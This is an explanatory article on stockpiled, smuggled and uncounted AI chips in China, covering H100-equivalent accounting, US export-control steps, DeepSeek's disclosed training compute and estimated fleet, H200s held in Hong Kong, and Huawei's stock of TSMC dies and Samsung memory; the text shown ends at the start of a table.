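# Stockpiled, smuggled and uncounted AI chips as hidden compute reserves

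## What a hidden compute reserve is and how chips are counted

A hidden compute reserve is a supply of AI chips, or of the parts and machines to make them, that a state holds or can use and that outside observers have not counted or have miscounted. "Compute" means processing power. AI companies need huge amounts of it to build models and run them for users, and governments now treat the chips that supply it as strategic goods. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls (rules that ban or require licenses for sales of certain goods to certain countries or firms) to limit how much compute reaches China. To judge whether those controls work, we need some idea of how much China already has, but public estimates are imprecise. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts chips by their route into Chinese hands, and the high end of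 its estimate is more than two and a half times the low end.

### From die to data centre

The word "chip" covers several different objects, and counts go wrong when people mix them up. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes most chips as smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components on each. In an AI chip, the die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the die. A factory joins die and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished package is sold under a name such as H100, the chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as its standard of comparison. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a guide to the sales database of the research institute Epoch AI, divides the cost of making Google's AI chips into die, memory, packaging,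 and a remainder for power delivery, circuit board and testing. A manufacturer needs all of these, so a warehouse of dies without memory contains no working AI chips.

Some packages hold more than one die. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has two. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors outside China, but he was counting dies. The usual count, by package, would be three million chips.

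Buyers then install the packages in servers, often eight to a server, or in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 Blackwell chips. Servers also contain ordinary processors, cooling and cables, which add to the price. One estimate that You and colleagues cite puts a complete eight-chip H100 server at about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Court papers and news reports about smuggling often give the value of servers in dollars, so dividing that value by the price of a bare chip overstates the number of chips. A cluster is a large number of servers networked into one machine. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about a million of the company's own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025.

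Training a model and serving it put different demands on this hardware. In training, thousands of chips work on a single job and exchange results at every step, so the job depends on fast arithmetic and fast connections between chips. Serving, or inference, means answering users' requests. The model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, and for each fragment the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again while doing relatively little arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to die, therefore often limits speed. Requests from different users are also independent, so an operator can spread them over many small sites. Google makes separate chips for the two jobs, and its training chips have more memory and cost roughly two to three times as much as its inference chips.

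### The H100-equivalent

Since chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It is a simple ratio:

H100e of a chip = peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100

"8-bit" refers to a compact number format that AI models can work with. The peak figure is the manufacturer's rating for ordinary ("dense") calculation, which excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is rated at about 296 trillion, so it counts as about 0.15 H100e (296 ÷ 1,979). A B200 in an NVL72 rack is rated at about 5,000 trillion, or roughly 2.5 H100e, so by this measure it is worth about 17 H20s. Multiplying a chip's ratio by the number of chips gives the size of a fleet in H100e.

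The H20 is also the chip for which the H100e unit is most misleading. Nvidia reduced its computing speed to satisfy the export controls but gave it high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. Chinese firms bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk is right, those chips could serve users about as well as the same number of H100s, more than six times the H100e count, though they would be a poor choice for training a large model.

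The conversion also leaves out other differences between chips. The H800, another China-only chip, had slower connections to other chips than the H100 but still counts as 1.0 H100e. So does the H200, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. For Chinese-designed chips, the rating itself may be a guess. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues double the chip's 16-bit rating to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or about 0.8 H100e. It is unclear whether Huawei's hardware and software come anywhere near that speed in practice, as ChinaTalk concedes.

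The number of chips is an estimate as well. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but does not consistently break it down by model, so You and colleagues assign the revenue to models using the company's remarks to investors, then divide by an estimated price per chip. Their method gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with the three million Huang reported, and 4.3 million chips of the previous generation, compared with his figure of four million. That is decent accuracy, but Nvidia is the best-documented seller. For Huawei, the database relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 910B shipments in 2024 ranged from 200,000 to 450,000.

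### What the controls covered, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, with a presumption that BIS would refuse most applications. The chip limits combined arithmetic speed with the speed of connections between chips, and covered Nvidia's A100 and H100.
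- October 2023: BIS rewrote the limits around a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), this closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China.
- December 2024: BIS extended the country-wide controls to high-bandwidth memory, a change that heads the list in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.
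- April 2025: The government required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale. The MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, met the same obstacle.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales of both chips to China, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. A rule of 15 January then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, under conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out.
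- November 2026: BIS required a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also added licence requirements for five countries where it saw a risk of diversion, among them Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary. BIS (2026) gave the purpose as preventing firms from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions.

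Permission to sell does not always lead to sales. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China two months after the president's announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Chinese firms could legally buy any chip that the rules did not yet cover. The table gives the periods when they could legally buy each of Nvidia's main chips, with dates from the rules and from You and colleagues.

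| Chip | H100e per chip | Lawful sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | June 2020 to October 2022 |
| A800 | 0.32 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | 1.0 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | February 2024 to April 2025; by licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | 1.0 | By case-by-case licence from January 2026 |
| B200 | About 2.5 | None by the end of 2025 |

### Four ways out of the count

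Firms can build up a reserve by buying chips before a ban takes effect. These purchases are legal and show up in the seller's accounts, so outsiders know roughly how many chips went to China, at least for models that Nvidia sold only there. (Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and ChinaTalk regards its estimate of China's share as one of its least certain.) The accounts don't show which firms still hold the chips or how they use them. Buyers often had time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes a while to write a rule, that the process can signal what is coming, and that temporary general licences may allow some sales to continue afterwards. It also cites a Chinese measure that may have helped. In 2020 China's market regulator approved an Nvidia acquisition on condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its processors. Firms can also stockpile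 dies, memory and chipmaking machines, which are harder to convert into a number of chips.

Smuggled chips are usually first sold in an ordinary sale to a buyer in a permitted country. A middleman then sends them on to China, a practice officials call diversion. Nvidia's worldwide total is still correct, but the split between countries is wrong. Researchers have to work from indictments, leaked documents and interviews with dealers, and then guess how much they have missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a central guess that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. That figure is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, and nobody has a way to test it.

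Chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries can be missing from an estimate of China's compute even if every sale was recorded, because the chips are in Malaysia or the United States and belong to someone else. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting them was generally lawful when it wrote, while ChinaTalk adds them to China's total. Two estimates can therefore differ widely even when they agree on the facts. Data on rentals is also scarce. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

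Observers also know of chips inside China that do little or no work. An unused H100 counts for as much H100e as one that runs constantly. You and colleagues warn that their figures cover chips that companies have made and sold, which may differ from the number in operation. Because some chips are idle, adding up sales overstates China's working capacity, while estimating from the models that Chinese firms train and serve misses hardware that its owners could switch on later.

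The four kinds overlap. A smuggled server can stand idle, and a chip from before the ban can sit in a half-empty data centre, so adding up the estimates for each kind would count some chips twice.

### Stocks and flows

A country's stock of AI chips is the number it holds on a given date, and the flow is the number it adds over a period. Next year's stock equals this year's, plus the chips that arrive, minus those that fail or are retired. You et al. estimate that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips of mixed ages, each with a life of five years. If no more arrive, it loses about 20,000 a year and has none left after five years. Smuggling in 20,000 a year would keep the stock at 100,000 for as long as the smuggling continued.

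Every chip that a factory assembles uses up some of its stockpiled dies or memory. Unlike other stockpiled goods, chipmaking machines can keep producing for as long as the owner can get spare parts and materials.

Even chips that still work matter less as rivals add newer ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 200,000 A100s in the two years before the first ban, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. About 25,000 B200s, or roughly 350 NVL72 racks, would match that. By April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 such racks a week, according to Nvidia statements cited by You and colleagues. At that rate, they would install the equivalent of China's two years of purchases in less than three days.

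Export controls mainly restrict new shipments and cannot bring back chips already in a Chinese data centre. Chips rented abroad are more exposed to new rules because their operators have to keep dealing with American suppliers and regulators.

### Why the evidence is mostly about China

Any state under export controls could build up such a reserve. Russia and North Korea were in the same group as China, the most restricted one, under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the US government chose not to enforce. But China was a large enough customer for Nvidia to design chips around each new rule, and those chips made up around 15% of the company's sales while their export was legal. Much of the public record consists of company accounts, licence decisions and criminal cases that came out of that trade and American efforts to restrict it. Selling controlled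 chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers there advertise openly enough for reporters to find them. The lack of similar cases from other countries is weak evidence that no other reserves exist, because few people have looked for them.

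## DeepSeek and the Nvidia chips bought before each ban

From 2020 to early 2025, Chinese companies lawfully bought almost two million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. Sales continued under American export controls because Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit each new limit.

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both an arithmetic limit and a connection limit. Nvidia therefore kept the A100's arithmetic speed, cut its connection speed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. ChinaTalk considers both chips barely worse than the originals. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, so Nvidia had to cut the H20's arithmetic speed instead, by about 85%.

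The table gives ChinaTalk's count of what China bought, which relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Number bought | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 13% |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 48% |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 | 5% |

Lawful purchases sped up after each of the first two bans. China bought roughly 30,000 H100e a year while the A100 was on sale, about 155,000 in the single year of the A800 and H800, and about 190,000 a year while it could buy the H20. The controls probably did not cause the increase, since ChatGPT appeared a month after the first ban and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. China's share of the world's supply still fell. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, according to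 *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis in which McGuire argues for keeping the controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, counting Huawei's chips but not smuggled or rented ones.

ChinaTalk estimates that lawful purchases total just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The high end is less than one and a half times the low end, compared with about seven times for smuggled chips. The range is narrow because sellers report these sales in their accounts and Nvidia made most of the chips only for China.

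ChinaTalk attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to the A100, but some of it must come from later chips. If China had bought no A100s, the total would still be about 400,000 H100e, which is above the low end of the interval. Among the later chips, the H20 is the most likely source of uncertainty because it makes up nearly half the total.

The interval is also a poor guide to how many of the chips still work, because ChinaTalk doesn't subtract those that have burnt out. By the end of 2026, the A100s that China bought before the first ban will be four to six years old, so many of them may have failed.

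### Rush orders

Buyers hurried to order chips before the second and third bans. In August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of that was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's count of 121,000 A800s for the whole time the chip was on sale. The other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024, after the ban took effect.

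Chinese companies also ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to the technology news site The Information. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 27 April 2025 show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the US government began to require a licence, and a further $2.5 billion of chips that the company could not ship. Probably less than a third of the orders arrived, so an estimate of China's stock based on reported orders would have been far too high.

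It is also hard to tell how much of the buying was stockpiling, since a firm would have placed the same order whether it feared a ban or had more users to serve. Chinese demand for the H20 jumped in early 2025 because companies wanted to offer DeepSeek's new models to their own customers.

### DeepSeek's disclosed training run

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the AI company DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that matched the best American ones on many tests. R1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, followed in January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Investors had assumed that such models needed enormous numbers of chips. DeepSeek had built one although it could not lawfully buy the best chips, so it either had chips that nobody had counted or needed fewer than people thought.

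In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reports that the V3 run used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. On the cluster of 2,048 H800s it describes, that would have taken about 57 days. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and, according to the report, excludes earlier research and test runs. The cluster is less than 2% of the H800s that ChinaTalk thinks China bought while they were legal.

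Outsiders can test whether the number is plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses on every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

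6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the 2.66 million GPU-hours of the main training stage. This is 17% of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or 35% of its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic that most labs used at the time. Meta reported around 40% of the 16-bit peak for Llama 3.1, so DeepSeek's hours are about what a competent team would need for a model of this size. The weakness of this check is that the number of training tokens comes only from DeepSeek, although anyone can download V3 and count its parameters.

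In a second article, which estimates China's compute from the work its chips do, ChinaTalk multiplies the disclosed hours by 1.5. It argues that Chinese labs have strong incentives to underreport, since a low figure makes them look efficient and suggests that they hold few restricted chips. The multiplier is a guess based on these incentives, with no direct evidence behind it. If it is right, the run took 4.2 million GPU-hours. The same 2,048 chips could supply that in 85 days, so DeepSeek would have needed four more weeks but no additional hardware.

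V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours between training it and training Llama 3.1. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, 11 times DeepSeek's figure, on a similar amount of text. That model uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. DeepSeek published the design, along with its methods for training in 8-bit arithmetic and for working around the slow connections between H800 chips.

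Turning V3 into R1 added little to the training cost. DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that this step cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the V3 run.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

The V3 figure puts almost no upper limit on the number of chips DeepSeek owns. A company with 50,000 H800s could have finished the run in a little over two days and would have reported the same number of GPU-hours. AI companies also need chips to test designs on smaller models, to make runs that go wrong and are abandoned, and to serve their users. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the price of one training run, so it isn't comparable to an American company's yearly spending on hardware, which pays for a whole fleet of chips, though many people compared the two in January 2025.

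Outside estimates of that fleet differ mainly in which chips they assume. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of the export controls. He gave no source. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), also estimated about 50,000 chips, but across the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. It estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest. Its total did not include another 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021.

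The two estimates sound alike and are far apart in computing power. Wang's comes to 50,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis's comes to about 28,000, if the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s:

- 10,000 A100s: 3,200 H100e
- 10,000 H800s: 10,000 H100e
- 10,000 H100s: 10,000 H100e
- 30,000 H20s: 4,500 H100e

Of the chips in this list, only the H100s were never legal to sell to China. Without them, DeepSeek would still have had nearly 18,000 H100e, more than eight times the cluster it described for V3. SemiAnalysis did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check these numbers. High-Flyer may also use some of the chips for trading.

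In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, which middlemen had installed in data centres in other countries, then taken apart and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres, called the idea far-fetched and promised to follow up any tip. In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably kept in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew.

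These accounts come from people whose evidence nobody else can examine. Nvidia's denials are not strong evidence either, since the company wants to keep selling to China and has limited means of tracking a chip after the first sale. The lack of official penalties doesn't reveal much either. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its Entity List, which names firms that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. The administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), which carries Reuters' account.

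DeepSeek itself has said little about its chips. It acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that it owns A100s and had used them for early experiments on smaller models, but it did not give a total. It has repeatedly complained of a shortage, and McGuire notes that it has named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper that accompanied its V3.2 model. These complaints are consistent with the smaller estimates, but they are weak evidence because a firm with a large secret fleet would also have reason to make them.

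Uncounted chips are therefore a poor explanation for V3. The disclosed hours match the size of the model, the published methods account for the savings, and lawful chips were more than sufficient. Hidden chips may still have helped DeepSeek develop the model. Finding a design that cuts the cost of training by a factor of ten takes many experiments, which the V3 report leaves out, and extra chips would have let researchers try more ideas at once. The case that DeepSeek used banned chips is stronger for its later models, because the allegations about Blackwells concern those models and DeepSeek has released no comparable count of hours and chips for them.

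The company's newest model, V4, came out in April 2026 and runs on Huawei's Ascend 950, but DeepSeek could have trained it on other chips. DeepSeek is preparing a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and no part of the site would open before late 2027. The site would be too big to equip from existing inventory, so it would depend mainly on how many chips Huawei can make in the coming years.

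### H20s and H200s since the bans eased

The United States allowed H20 sales to China again in August 2025, under license, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. McGuire, writing that December, thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because Chinese firms were so short of compute. The events of 2026 fit that explanation poorly, because Beijing kept out most H200s even though the United States had offered them and they have more than six times the processing power of the H20.

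Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at around $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so demand from companies was not the problem. Licences do not seem to have been the main obstacle either. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, though none had yet received a chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In July Kessler told Congress that deliveries to the mainland and Hong Kong had begun but were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

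More chips moved in the following months. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the H200s outside the mainland to protect the market for Chinese chips. Regulators allowed them to ship the H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, according to the summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

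On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. That is about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre products that quarter.

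The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, because in mid-July Kessler had called shipments to both Hong Kong and the mainland trivial. The lower number fits the deliveries to the mainland, where several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. Ten such companies would have received about 100,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or had sold them to server makers in other countries. The two sources may also have been wrong about the quantity.

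If the figure of 600,000 H200s is right, those chips, at one H100e each, would hold more computing power than all the chips China lawfully bought from Nvidia and AMD between 2020 and early 2025. They would also be much better for training than the H20s that make up nearly half of that older stock. McGuire estimated that the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

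For now these chips can do little work. Hong Kong cannot supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the other parts of the servers. If Chinese companies have already paid for the chips, Beijing could add them to the country's usable supply by approving their import to the mainland, a few kilometres away. If the chips still belong to Nvidia or a server maker, the owner could sell them elsewhere.

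## Huawei's stock of foreign chip dies and memory

Huawei's reserve consists of parts, unlike the H200s in Hong Kong, which are finished chips. The company has been assembling dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea into Ascend AI chips. These parts are harder for outsiders to count than Nvidia's sales because another company ordered the dies and much of the memory reached Huawei through other Chinese buyers. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but later estimates put the year's output at about 800,000. An estimate based on Chinese factories' capacity would miss the parts Huawei had already stockpiled, which may explain some of the gap.

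### Dies made by TSMC

Huawei designs its own chips and has mostly paid other companies to make them. One was Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. That left SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 analysis, estimates that a wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory prints dies) has room for about 80 of Huawei's Ascend dies. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 dies on an SMIC wafer worked fully.

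Huawei regained access to TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot reports that two people told Reuters that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. TSMC then made the dies and shipped them to China. In a September 2026 study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and values the purchases at roughly $500 million. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

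The arrangement came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. It told TSMC before publishing the result, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. According to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, TSMC had also received a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Ascend.

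TSMC has acknowledged only that a chip it made for one customer might have ended up with a restricted company or in that company's product, in an annual report quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*. TSMC also argued in the report that a manufacturer can see little of how others use its chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). That is partly fair, since a contract chipmaker works from a customer's layout and may never see the finished product. But TSMC recognised the suspicious order, so its staff could evidently identify a likely AI processor from the design, at least once they knew what to look for.

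The Commerce Department opened an investigation, and Reuters' sources said the penalty could exceed $1 billion. Fines can reach twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would require sales of at least $500 million, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The US government also tried to close the route. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in January 2025 requires contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, they can overcome that presumption if, for example, an approved designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits, or if the chipmaker packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. CSIS thought the rule would probably keep Huawei out of TSMC but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to act as a front. But Patel, Kourabi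 and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, that they believe Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches from TSMC eight months after the rule. If so, SMIC would have had more capacity left for AI dies.

Officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than two million dies from TSMC, while Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The officials gave a minimum, so the two counts don't strictly conflict, but the difference is enough for about 450,000 of Huawei's best chips, and there are no public shipping records to check the counts against. Either number of dies would have helped Huawei a lot. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which was nine months of its entire output on the 7-nanometre process it used for Ascends.

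Huawei's chips still contained TSMC dies a year after the discovery. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analysis of the 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights later reported finding TSMC dies in several samples, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers. These teardowns are the best physical evidence for the stock, but they can't show how large it was or how many other 910Cs contained SMIC dies.

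### Memory bought before the December 2024 rule

Memory was easier to get. As CSIS points out, American controls concentrated on processors until the end of 2024, so Chinese firms could still buy HBM in bulk. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron made it in large quantities. Micron had stopped selling it to China in 2023, and SK Hynix had sold out its 2024 production. Samsung had HBM to spare because, according to Patel and colleagues, it had failed to win business from Western AI chip designers.

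Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies began buying more of Samsung's HBM in early 2024 because they expected a ban. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to the Reuters report *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Dawn, 2024). Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best memory on sale but was the type Huawei used in its Ascend chips.

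Buyers had plenty of warning because news of the planned restrictions leaked in the summer of 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect only on 2 December, and sellers had until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions. CSIS calls the delay an egregious failure.

The rule covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that. Patel and colleagues describe it as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, which is too narrow. With narrow exceptions, Samsung needed a licence to send even HBM2E to China after December, so Huawei had no easy lawful way to add to its stock.

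Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that reached China, including 11.4 million from Samsung. They say Samsung shipped seven million of these in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. That would be about 240,000 stacks a day, and the month's total would roughly equal Huawei's use in all of 2025. But the same article also describes the rush as lasting a quarter. Epoch AI adopts the 13 million figure and dates the purchases to the last few months of 2024, which is safer given this inconsistency.

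The total of 13 million memory stacks is less well supported than its repetition suggests, because Epoch AI did not count the stacks independently. CSIS's industry sources said only that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory, mostly from Samsung, to last at least a year. If Huawei received four-fifths of the stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, they would have lasted about a year and a half at the 2025 rate of use. This is consistent with the CSIS account, but a considerably smaller stockpile would be too.

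It is also unclear whether all of these purchases were lawful. Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese firms until the deadline, but Huawei was under separate sanctions. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei, and CSIS's sources thought shell companies might have been involved. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). If that is true, someone else must have supplied the SK Hynix memory that TechInsights found in the 910C.

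### How many chips the parts could make

A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The older 910B needs one die and four stacks. The number of 910Cs that Huawei can assemble is therefore:

910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

Thirteen million stacks of memory are enough for about 1.6 million chips, and TSMC's 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million, so with no other supply, Huawei would have run out of dies slightly before it ran out of memory. But Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Together that makes about 5.4 million dies, which would need more than 21 million stacks, so memory was the scarcer part.

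China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest this. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print chips.

Huawei also loses parts during packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. At 80%, the 13 million stacks would yield about 1.3 million working 910Cs. Each counts as about 0.8 H100e, so the stock of memory could have supported just over a million H100e. That is more than twice what China legally bought from Nvidia and AMD between 2020 and early 2025.

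In practice, the chips are less useful than this suggests. DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when serving models and was unattractive for training them.

### How long the memory lasted

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had entered 2026 with enough stockpiled foreign HBM to make another 280,000 910Cs.

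Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, then subtracts the memory used in Huawei's chips in late 2024 and 2025, including chips ruined during packaging. The table shows this calculation beside the same one using Patel and colleagues' production figures, which cover all of 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues say most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, and the table counts every chip they do not identify as a 910C as a 910B.

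| Millions of 16-gigabyte stacks | Epoch AI's production figures | Patel and colleagues' production figures |
|---|---|---|
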